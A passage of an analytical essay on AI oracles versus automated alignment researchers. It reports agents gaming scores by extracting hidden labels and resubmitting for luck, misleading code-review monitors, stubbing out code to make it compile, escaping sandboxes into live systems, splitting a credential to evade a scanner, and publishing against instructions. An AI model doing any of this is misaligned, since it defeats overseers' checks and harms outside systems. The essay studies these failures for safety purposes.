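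Sumner read "a lot of the code", comparing the old and new versions side by side, and spent most of the 11 days watching the output for problems. But his confidence came mainly from other checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and two others, which saw only the change, looked for reasons it was wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies. Bun also had a large set of automated tests written in a different language, so the same tests could run against the new version. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. When something went wrong, he changed the instructions that produced the code instead of repairing the code by hand.

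Some of the problems came from the agents' own commands. Two minutes into the main run, several copies of Claude began to interfere with one another's work, and one issued a command that throws away unsaved changes. Sumner stopped the run and forbade that group of commands. Later, when asked to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Tests used up the machine's disk space and crashed it several times.

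Sumner writes that the port introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and then didn't, and that his team has fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and he writes that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026), a programmer, found the names of 563 Rust files in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer and concluded that the port was in use on millions of devices. Everything else here comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

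One of the regressions suggests that reading code has limits too. The Zig version checked a function's result inside an "assert" statement, and Zig runs the function whether or not the check is active. The Rust version used a statement that looks almost identical, but the compiler removes it from the released program, along with the function call inside it. As a result, the program worked in developers' test builds but not in users' copies. A person comparing the two versions line by line could easily have approved the change.

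The port is good evidence that people can sometimes run mostly unread code and get a good result, but it depended on conditions that alignment experiments rarely meet. Sumner knew what the new code should do, because the old program already behaved correctly in most respects and the tests recorded that behavior. A researcher who asks for a new training method has no earlier version to compare it with. Her main check is the student's score, and a script that reads the correct labels will raise that score.

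### Ten harmful scripts

The testers' results allow a rough comparison of the ways a researcher might handle AI-written scripts. Suppose that over some months an AI gives her 10 scripts that would do real harm, scattered among thousands of harmless ones, and that the rates from Anthropic's experiment apply to them.

| What happens before a script runs | Harmful scripts that run, out of 10 |
|---|---|
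| Nobody reads it | 10 |
| A person checks it, after 50 or more other requests | 9.5 |
| A person checks it as the average tester did | 8.6 |
| The classifier checks it | 1.1 |
| The classifier checks it, then a person like the average tester | 1.0 |

On these figures, tired human review prevents little more than one of the 10 accidents. If the classifier performed as badly as it did on the 52 real cases, 1.7 harmful scripts would run instead of 1.1, which is still far fewer than a tired reviewer would miss.

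These rates come from permission prompts and may not carry over to research code. A prompt usually shows a short command, while a training script can have hundreds of lines, with a harmful one in the middle. A person who skims the script would probably do worse than the testers. A researcher who reads it to understand her own experiment might do much better, just as users pay more attention to plans than to commands.

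The classifier's rate is even less certain. Its rules cover harms such as destroying data, sending private files elsewhere, weakening security and interfering with other people's work, but not a script that measures the wrong thing without anyone noticing. In alignment research that may be the worst outcome, because people could use the result to decide whether a more capable system is safe. Some laboratories have AI monitors read research agents' code and reasoning partly to catch such errors. The classifier also checks only the commands that pass through it. If a researcher copies a script from a chat window into her own terminal, the first row of the table applies, whatever software she has installed.

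The table also assumes that the harmful scripts are accidents. An AI that chose scripts for their effects would favour the ones that reviewers approve, and the average rate for dangerous commands would be a poor guide to those. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier against attacks built to get past it. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 per cent of the attacks, down from 12 per cent. Nobody has published a comparable test of tired people, who would presumably also do worse against an adversary than against random mistakes.

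### Where arrangement 3 belongs

For most safety purposes, arrangement 3 belongs with direct execution. The argument that an oracle is safe because a person stands between its answers and the world holds only if that person stops a good share of the harmful answers. A researcher who doesn't read the scripts stops no harmful ones before they run, and one who glances at them may stop very few. It is also doubtful that her decision to run them would count as informed under the legal test. Arrangement 3 can even be worse than arrangement 4, which at least has a sandbox.

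She chose the question, may have approved a plan, and can stop a run that looks wrong. But the people who supervise an AAR also choose its problem and can shut it down, so these controls don't make arrangement 3 more like an oracle. Unlike them, she also has to start each run herself. The experiments stop when she goes home, which limits how many unread scripts can run in a day. This limit is useful, but it is a difference in degree between arrangement 3 and an AAR.

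Even if the oracle is meant only for careful users, a rule that they must read the code doesn't ensure that they will. Such a rule describes arrangement 2, and the 1,053 testers were formally in that arrangement, since each could see the command and had a button to refuse it. Most of them still behaved like people in arrangement 3, and more so as their sessions went on. The same person using the same software can move from arrangement 2 to arrangement 3 within a day.

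Advice in plain words may have a milder form of the problem. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 68,000 publicly available prompts to chat models and another 140,000 donated by 52 people. Users increasingly asked the models to make personal judgements and decisions for them, and the donors underestimated how often they did so. The study left out tasks done by agents and dealt with matters like careers and relationships, so it isn't direct evidence about research. A person who acts on advice also has to carry it out herself, so she at least knows what she is doing, unlike someone who runs a script she hasn't opened.

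The testers' results weaken the case for a difference in kind, because whether people run an oracle's code without reading it depends on their habits, which can change within a working day. A laboratory that says its AI only suggests code could test how well its researchers check that code as Anthropic's vendor did, by inserting known faults into the scripts they receive and counting how many they catch.

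## What AI researchers did when they ran their own experiments

An AAR can start its own experiments, whereas an oracle needs a researcher to start each script, even if the researcher doesn't read it. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 recorded what agents did when they could run their own experiments, including how they cheated. The cheating helps show whether running experiments makes an AI different in kind, because some of the tricks required the ability to act and others could be done with words alone.

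### Nine agents on one problem

Wen and colleagues first got a human result to compare with their agents' result. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers on a set of paired chat replies, and their best attempt recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The nine agents then recovered 0.97 of it in five days, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The difference between 0.23 and 0.97 overstates the agents' lead. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' combined 800. The agents could also send predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever methods happened to suit the test examples. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this. A method chosen that way will usually do worse on new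 examples.

In a fairer test on other data, people applied the agents' two best methods to maths and coding problems, adjusting the settings but not the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, where it doubled the human baseline. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made coding results worse.

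The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 was less encouraging, with a gain of only half a point. The method Wen and colleagues describe trying had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the small student, so the trial apparently didn't test the one that reached 0.97. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported that the winning method had failed in production, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the tested method the agents' most effective. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of drawing out Sonnet 4's own judgement of the replies was too crude. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they worked on.

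In an informal comparison while developing the agents, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance, roughly as an oracle would. The agents made much slower progress with that pool. Many of the ideas sounded principled but didn't work, and an agent choosing its own ideas would have dropped them after the first bad results. They did not check this at full scale, but the result fits the earlier argument that much of an agent's advantage comes from letting each step depend on the last.

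People still influenced the results by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human baseline.

This study is a clear case of arrangement 4, in which the AI runs its code in a sandbox. Wen and colleagues don't describe anyone reading the code before it ran. They had a dashboard for watching the experiments, and they examined the results and methods afterwards. They report that understanding and verifying a method took far less time than inventing one would have. They also report that people can still understand the agents' ideas, though Wen and colleagues don't expect that to last.

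### Ten faults and an AI that read the code

Chen and colleagues assigned five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to each of their ten faults. The copies worked for up to 48 hours on a target model with between two and seven billion parameters. Before training anything, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, with no results in it. The system then froze the paper so the agent couldn't change its account of the method to suit the outcome.

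A separate copy of Opus 4.8 then read the code and rejected any method that used benchmark data, copied the behaviour of the agent or another leading model, or used a larger model to generate training data. A second monitor compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out something a reader would need to repeat the experiment. Approval covered only that exact version of the code, and the scoring system rejected any other version.

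An AI read every method before it ran, and no person had to. The study still belongs in arrangement 4, although its agents could also search the web and, in the usual version, nobody reads the code first. This early review weakens one of the four claims in the case for a break, that review comes only after the work has had its effects. An AAR's code can be read before it runs, unlike a researcher's script in arrangement 3. It is harder to say how much the review is worth, because the reader and the writer were the same model and may share blind spots.

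The agents' methods reduced all ten faults. On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method for each fault beat the original model, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But the models' scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The check for side effects let these drops through because it had too few test questions to detect a loss smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

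Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had up to eight hours to write a proposal, which the team then ran faithfully. On all seven faults for which people proposed ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so.

These people worked under the same conditions as an AI that only answers questions. Each gave one written answer, somebody else carried it out, and nobody showed them the result and asked for a better one. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' figure is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained a model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it, and they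 differed mainly in the refinements. This suggests a good written answer can contain the main idea, and that much of the agents' advantage came from being able to try again.

The last experiment used a model close to a real product. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct the ten faults in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It could create only training data, and it tested more than 50 sets in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced these figures, and the audit covered only those ten faults.

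### How the agents cheated

Wen and colleagues found that the agents cheated in four ways, none of which the researchers had predicted. When the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

First, agents used shortcuts in the data. In the maths task, the student had to judge whether an answer to a problem was right. One agent found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct and told the student to choose it, which made the teacher unnecessary. In the coding task, agents grouped programs by the model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct.

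Agents also selected lucky training runs. They trained the same method with many random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples, and kept the run that scored best. In the extreme case, an agent used the best-scoring model to train the next generation of models and then repeated the process.

Agents also extracted hidden labels from the scoring server. To learn one label, an agent can change only that prediction and submit again. If the score rises, the new prediction is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Suppose a test has 1,000 examples, the teacher scores 60 per cent and the ceiling is 80 per cent. Changing one prediction moves the student's score by 0.1 points, and so moves the PGR by 0.1/20, or 0.005. This is small, but the server reports scores exactly. The agents estimated which five examples they were least sure of and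 obtained those labels. Five labels would have added at most 0.025 to the PGR in this invented test, so they alone can't explain a score of 0.97, but an agent could have used the same method on many more examples.

In the coding task, agents wrote tests for the programs and ran them, which gave them the correct labels without the teacher or the student.

Chen and colleagues looked for cheating more systematically. After each run, an AI monitor scanned the full record, including the agent's reasoning, and Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4 per cent, and excluded them. The categories overlap:

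- In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that chance would give it a higher score.
- In 10 it wrote training data that copied the format of a benchmark and tried to keep the monitor from noticing.
- In 8 it tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a banned plan as a permitted one.

Resubmitting can raise a method's best score because scores are noisy. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 10 identical runs will on average be about 3 points above the method's true value. Only one of the 39 cases reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky resubmission of a method that already worked.

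The 2.4 per cent includes failed attempts but leaves out any that the monitor missed. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on reward could tamper with the scoring or the evaluation.

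### Which tricks an oracle could have managed

If the same model had only been able to write answers, and a person had done whatever they proposed, some of the tricks would have worked just as well, but others would have needed something a written answer couldn't contain.

| Trick | Found by | What an oracle's answer could contain | What else had to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most common answer | Wen and colleagues | The whole method | Someone runs it |
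| Grouping programs by the model that wrote them | Wen and colleagues | The method, if the oracle has seen examples | Someone learns which groups are better |
| Keeping the luckiest seed | Wen and colleagues | Advice or a script | Many scored runs |
| Extracting hidden labels | Wen and colleagues | A script, without the labels | Repeated scoring |
| Running the programs being judged | Wen and colleagues | The tests, without the results | Someone or something runs them |
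| Resubmitting an unchanged method | Chen and colleagues | Advice | Repeated scoring |
| Copying a benchmark's format | Chen and colleagues | The training data | Someone trains on it |
| Disguising a banned plan | Chen and colleagues | The whole deception | Someone believes it |

An AI that only answers questions could still mislead a reviewer, the trick that sounds most like scheming, because this takes only words and anyone who reads its answer is a reviewer. If all 39 cases fall into the three categories, between 13 and 18 of them involved copying a benchmark's format or misleading the reviewer. A system that never ran a command could have done either, so restricting the AI to answering questions would not have prevented those cases.

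A person reading the code might not catch the data shortcuts either. Taking the most common answer is a respectable technique in other settings, and the code shows it plainly. To see the problem, the reader would have to realise that the method no longer tests whether a weak teacher can train a stronger student.

Getting the hidden labels required interaction, because they were on the server and reasoning alone could not have produced them. Running the programs likewise required execution. But neither required an AAR, because an oracle could write a script that changes one prediction at a time and records the score, and a researcher who ran it without reading it would send the submissions herself. All eight tricks are therefore possible in arrangement 3. In arrangement 2 she would have a good chance of stopping the label script, since there is no innocent reason to keep submitting the same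 predictions with one changed. She would be less likely to object to tests for the programs, because testing is the normal way to find out whether a program works.

The agents were more persistent than an oracle. Wen and colleagues tried limiting the number of submissions, and the cheating stopped only at very severe limits, such as 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways. An oracle that had written one script could not have responded to a new limit unless its user told it about the limit and asked for another script. Most users would probably do that routinely for an ordinary error message. Agents can make many more attempts, but that is a difference in degree.

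The design of the experiment also affected which tricks were possible. Chen and colleagues' agents submitted trained models and never saw the test examples, so they couldn't change predictions one at a time. The researchers also foresaw that a model can look safer by refusing more requests. In a week-long run, 12 agents tried to reduce ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, and the scoring system rejected any submission that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. It rejected 73 of 340 submissions, 69 of them at least partly for this reason. The best rejected method scored 48.0 and the best accepted one 21.6, so without the rule the agents would have appeared to do more than twice as well. An AI that only answers questions could have recommended the same rejected method if asked for the highest-scoring one.

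### Agents that reached real systems

Both studies kept their agents' commands mostly inside sandboxes. Agents in other tests have affected outside systems, which is closer to arrangement 5, although their builders had not intended it. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic was the second large AI laboratory to disclose such hacks that month (Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026).

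The effects were real but limited. In the most serious case, the model obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, a harmful software package that the model published ran on 15 systems within about an hour. On 9 September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and SecurityWeek reports that it was discovered in August while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine adds that Anthropic widened the search to 481 million records and found no others.

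The incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, and none of the agents was doing alignment research. The people running Anthropic's tests had told the models to break into a machine and retrieve a secret, and had left out the monitoring and filters that protect the public versions. An AAR told to raise a benchmark score has much less reason to attack anybody. The six runs also made up only about one in every 23,500 searched. So the incidents are poor evidence of how often an AAR would reach outside systems.

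These incidents are better evidence about sandboxes. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, and both the company and its testing partner believed this, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open. The two companies thought they were running arrangement 4 but were running arrangement 5, and they found out months after the earliest incident. The two organisations Anthropic had contacted by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything. If the difference in kind lies between these two arrangements, a laboratory can move from one to the other by mistake through a network setting.

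To publish the package, the model first had to open an email account and then register on a public website. Anthropic thinks a human participant who had to go to such lengths would probably have realized that this was no longer just a test. A person carrying out an oracle's advice one step at a time would have had that chance to notice, but a person running a single script without reading it might not have.

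### A research result that escaped

One outside effect came from AI research, though the research was about efficiency, not alignment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate during training. It had been told to post results only on the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's rules, which called for submissions on the public code site GitHub. Its sandbox blocked outside access, so it spent an hour finding a weakness and then posted the result. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

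OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cite it. One of the six came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest.

An oracle could not have got out of the sandbox. But if it had given the same schedule to a researcher who chose to publish it, the later records would probably look much the same, because the schedule spread through people, and one other AI, reading and using it. In this case, OpenAI had decided against publication and the model published anyway. This is a stronger example of an AI acting without human approval than anything in the two alignment studies, where people had agreed in advance to let the agents run experiments.

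In a different test, the same model found that other systems had solved its problem and tried to recover their private solutions from the evaluation system. A scanner detected a credential in the model's code and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two pieces and joined them only when the code ran, so the whole credential never appeared in the code being scanned. This resembles the extraction of hidden labels, since in both cases an agent tried to get the answers through the scoring system. It is also a real example of the problem with approving commands one at a time.

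OpenAI suspended internal access to the model after incidents like these. It then trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine, which did no damage because it timed out before it could run.

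## Whether reversibility marks the line

OpenAI could close its agent's submission to the NanoGPT contest, but the other participants would still know the training schedule. The same agent's command to kill every process on its machine would probably have done less lasting damage, because people can restart processes. The comparison suggests drawing the line at irreversibility, meaning that people cannot undo an output's effects with acceptable effort or expense once they notice them. On this proposal, an AI's output is dangerous when it is irreversible, and it matters much less whether the output was an answer or a command.

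| | People can undo the effect | People cannot undo the effect |
|---|---|---|
| The AI answers a question | It recommends a poor learning rate, and the researcher trains the student again | It tells a stranger how to make a dangerous pathogen |
| The AI runs a command | It trains the student in a sandbox, which the builders then wipe | It deletes the only copy of data that nobody can collect again |

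Every cell has a realistic example, so an oracle can do lasting harm and an AAR can do work that leaves almost no trace.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, take nearly the opposite view. They write that a chatbot's failures are "visible and recoverable", because the user notices the error and discards the answer before anything else has changed. When an agent deletes a record, submits a form or sends a payment, the effect outlasts the conversation. They regard this as more than a difference in severity.

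They are probably right about most conversations with chatbots. But their description requires the user to notice an error, and instructions for making a pathogen may be harmful because they contain no errors.

### Facts that stay disclosed

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) catalogues the ways true information can cause harm or help someone cause it. A "data hazard" is a specific piece of information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An "idea hazard" is a general idea that can be dangerous without the details. The idea of using fission to make a bomb may be enough for a capable team to develop one, and so may a demonstration that such a bomb works. An "attention hazard" arises when someone points to an especially harmful possibility that is already public. An oracle could create any of these hazards by answering a question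 truthfully.

Bostrom doesn't sort these hazards by whether people can undo them, but he quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said after the war that physicists had known sin, "and this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". People can easily copy information, and nobody can remove it from a reader's memory. Trying to suppress it can also spread it further. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

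Disclosure still comes in degrees. A researcher who gets a dangerous answer in a private session can keep it to herself until she publishes it. Some answers also add little to what is already public. For example, the genomes of Ebola and smallpox were available when Bostrom wrote. In alignment research, the Claude model that wrote training data to make a small model misaligned, while evading a monitor, was producing something a saboteur could use. The experiment was easy to clean up, but publishing the recipe would be hard to undo.

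Bostrom's argument shows that some answers are irreversible, but it doesn't cover persuasive lies or honest mistakes because he deliberately leaves out harm from false information.

### What it takes to undo an action

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky actions by AI agents, gives the definition from classical planning theory, the study of how programs choose sequences of actions. An action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes instead of two:

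| Class | What undoing it takes | Zhai and colleagues' example | An example from the running experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Reading a file | Reading the teacher's labels |
| Reversible | An action that exactly cancels it | Creating a file, then deleting it | Saving a new copy of the student |
| Compensable | A further action that leaves things acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction | Posting a wrong score on the agents' forum, then a correction |
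| Irreversible | Nothing works, or the cost is prohibitive | Deleting unique data that has no backup | Deleting the only record of how the runs went |

The boundary between the last two classes depends on how hard the damage is to undo. If an agent deletes the only copy of the four-billion-parameter student, the researcher can train another in less than two hours. The same command applied to a company's largest model could destroy months of work, so a label such as "deletes a model" doesn't determine the class.

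Zhai and colleagues prove that an agent that has taken an irreversible action cannot fully satisfy a later instruction that conflicts with that action. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. Even a more intelligent planner can't unsend an email, so the remedy is to change the agent's tools or delay the irreversible steps.

They also separate an agent's context, meaning the text it works from, from the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can't return a person who has read an oracle's answer to their earlier state. The opinion experiments showed that beliefs fade, but nobody can reset them on request.

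Zhai and colleagues offer a number for comparing tasks, the reversibility ratio:

ρ = (tools in the idempotent or reversible classes) / (all available tools)

If six of an agent's eight tools take actions that are easy to undo, its ratio ρ is 0.75. The paper concludes that a run of n steps will contain on average at least (1 − ρ)n actions that are costly or impossible to undo, which would be 50 in a run of 200. That holds only if the agent uses its costly tools at least as often as the others. An agent might have a delete command and never use it, so the ratio describes the toolkit better than the run.

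Researchers in reinforcement learning had earlier tried to put a similar idea into an agent's reward. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind proposed "relative reachability", which penalises an agent for putting states of the world out of reach. In a simple version, the penalty is

(1 / |S|) × the sum, over every state s, of max(R(b, s) − R(c, s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, c is the current state, and b is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. R(x, s) is 1 if the agent could get from x to s, and 0 if it couldn't. In a world of 100 states, an action that puts 40 of them out of reach gets a penalty of 0.4. Alexander Turner and colleagues soon proposed "attainable utility preservation", which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals after an action with how well it could have pursued them after doing nothing.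 It penalises gains as well as losses.

Both groups first tested their measures in small simulated grids, where a program can compute which states are reachable. A laboratory has no list of states to compute from. The formulas are still relevant because they apply to answers and commands alike. If the states include what people know, disclosing a secret makes every state in which it is still secret unreachable.

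### Building an undo button

Recent work on agents has concentrated on engineering ways to reverse changes. *POLAR* describes systems that borrow the "saga" method from databases, which gives each step of a long job a compensating action and runs those actions in reverse order after a failure. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both an agent and its environment to a saved checkpoint but lets the agent keep information from its failed attempts. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a copy of an agent's entire long-term memory whenever it changes, so that a user can ask in plain words to restore an earlier version.

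These tools work best on things the agent's operator controls. ChronoMem does not attempt to reverse effects on outside services. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before any destructive action to recover from it, but concedes that this may not work for sent emails or requests to other companies' systems, and recommends human approval for those. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and a way to undo an outside effect such as a payment was rarer still. Better engineering could therefore make an AAR's mistakes inside a laboratory much easier to repair, but it would not help once an oracle has told a stranger a dangerous fact.

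### Forty calls in five thousand

Anthropic's figure of 0.8 per cent is the best available estimate of how often agents take irreversible actions. It comes from a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are requests by a model to use a tool, for instance to run a command or send a message. The calls came through the company's public API, which other firms' software uses to access its models. Claude judged that about 8,000 of them appeared irreversible. At that rate, a research run of 5,000 calls would contain about 40.

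The figure is useful as a rough order of magnitude. Claude did the rating, and Anthropic could check it only where it had suitable internal data. Small errors matter because the calls being counted are rare. If Claude had wrongly marked one harmless call in 200, those mistakes would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000. If it had missed calls it should have marked, the true rate would be higher.

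Whether an action counts as irreversible also depends on the definition. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable. Many of the 8,000 calls may also have been what the user wanted, as emails to customers usually are.

It is also unclear how well the rate applies to alignment research. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't tell real work from tests. An AAR in a sealed sandbox might make no irreversible calls in 5,000, while one that manages a shared cluster might make hundreds. Claude also judged each call separately, so the estimate misses any harm that came from a sequence of calls.

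### Why Anthropic's rules use more than reversibility

When Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode, it graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A 0 was a fully reversible action confined to the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all of its source code. Anthropic used a separate scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

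The harm scale mixes reversibility with how far the damage spreads and how much there is. Deleted rows count as a 7 even if a company can restore them from a good backup. The example at the top of the scale is a disclosure, which fits the table at the start of this section, since a leak is more like an oracle's dangerous answer than like a deletion.

The classifier in auto mode targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. In Anthropic's example, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete branches (separate lines of work) from the shared copy of the code. The classifier would block this because the request was vague and the deletion was destructive and irreversible. Edits to files inside the project skip the check because version control keeps a history that people can review.

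The classifier also has rules for actions that are easy to undo, such as switching off logging. An administrator can switch logging back on in seconds, but will never have a record of what happened while it was off.

Under the default rules in Anthropic's configuration guide, a user can authorise a destructive action by describing it specifically. For example, asking Claude to "force-push this branch" is enough to let it overwrite the shared history. But the classifier blocks data exfiltration (sending private data to an outside destination) whatever the user requests. To send the data anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Anthropic seems to consider disclosure the less acceptable mistake, perhaps because the user may own the branch but often has no right to give away the data.

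What counts as outside depends on the configuration. By default, the classifier trusts only the agent's working folder and the shared code repositories connected to it. It blocks uploads to a company's own cloud storage until someone adds that storage to the trusted list. A configuration change can therefore allow an upload that was previously blocked, although its effects are just as hard to reverse.

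### When nobody presses undo

The ability to undo an action helps only if someone notices that something has gone wrong. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) gives an agent a tool for returning to an earlier state and instructs it to use the tool when its current approach is no longer worth continuing, for example when it keeps repeating actions without progress. An agent that has misread its task and believes it is doing well has no reason to use the tool.

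The user may not find out either. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested whether agents would act on incomplete results. Of the 12 agents that did so in one condition, 11 told the user in at most half of those runs. In a version where the action was an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned that there had been another match in 63 per cent of the runs where it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

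If a laboratory keeps backups for 90 days, it can repair a deletion that someone notices within that time. So whether a command is reversible can depend on how often the laboratory checks its records. One of Anthropic's 2026 incidents took about seven months to be discovered.

Other people can also act on a mistake before it is reversed. Suppose an AAR overwrites a data file, and a colleague trains a model on the wrong version and reports the result. Restoring the file is easy, but it doesn't correct her model, her report or decisions based on the report.

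A series of steps that people could each reverse can also have a result they can't. In the trial by Wen and colleagues, agents that extracted hidden labels could undo each changed prediction in the next submission. But after enough submissions an agent would know the answers to the test, and undoing the changes would not make them secret again. The researchers would have to write a new test or wipe everything the agents had kept. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite work that found a similar problem in chains of tool calls, where no step checks whether the one before it succeeded.

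### A safety assessment that is wrong

The hardest case for the proposal is a misleading document. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that alignment research done by AI agents could convince developers that a badly misaligned system is safe to deploy, even if the agents are not scheming.

Such a programme exists to produce this document, an estimate of how likely it is that the next agent isn't scheming. The estimate has to be calibrated, so that claims made with 95 per cent confidence turn out true about 95 per cent of the time. It depends on two judgements that are hard to check. First, researchers have to judge how much they can learn from substitutes such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, because nobody can safely give an advanced AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what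 happens. Second, they have to decide how to combine many results whose errors may be related.

Bowkis and colleagues call such work "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", meaning tasks that have no clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge. Human research contains mistakes of this kind too, but they expect those of AI agents to be harder to find, for five reasons:

- Training on human approval tends to remove the errors that reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss.
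- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
- Copies of one model share their training, so their errors are likely to coincide.
- Agents produce so much research that reviewers may rush, and may not see how the results depend on each other.
- Some arguments about very advanced systems may be impossible for people to follow.

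A hypothetical example shows how related errors can mislead. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a new agent is scheming, and it passes ten tests, each reported in a different paper. An honest agent always passes each test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that the agent is scheming falls to about one in 9,200. Now suppose that all ten tests rest on the same assumption about how such agents work, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is false, in which case a scheming agent would pass them all. The chance that the agent is scheming is then about one in 46. Even though no paper has reported a false result, treating the tests as independent understates the chance of scheming by a factor of about 200.

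Later experiments usually expose a mistake in physics, but in alignment people might discover one only after deploying the system, which could be too late. The error could also carry over to later agents, since each would help assess its successor.

They support their argument with some examples but do not measure how often this would happen. They cite reports from AI companies that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. They accept that people can catch many of today's errors fairly easily. Their case therefore depends on errors becoming harder to detect as the research gets more difficult, which is plausible but nobody has yet shown.

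A critic could reply that developers can release a system to a few users, watch it and withdraw it. That would work for systems too weak to do lasting damage. Bowkis and colleagues think people can also test alignment methods reliably on these systems, so the disagreement is about stronger ones.

The suggested remedies also have problems. Developers could train agents on research tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks people can't check, but it is hard to measure whether it does. They could also split a hard judgement into easier ones, but someone still has to recombine the parts and allow for the possibility that their errors are related.

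This case is hard to place in the two-by-two table. The assessment is an answer, and its writers can withdraw it in a minute. Deployment looks reversible too, since the company can switch the system off. But the effects of whatever the system did before anybody noticed would last. Whether the assessment counts as reversible therefore depends on how many of these later steps one includes.

An oracle could write the same assessment from experiments that people had run. It could tend to make the same kinds of errors that reviewers miss, and its arguments could be just as hard to follow. An AAR is more dangerous because it adds to the volume of research and may design the flawed tests itself. But in either case, after reading the assessment, people take the step that might be irreversible.

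### Reach and review

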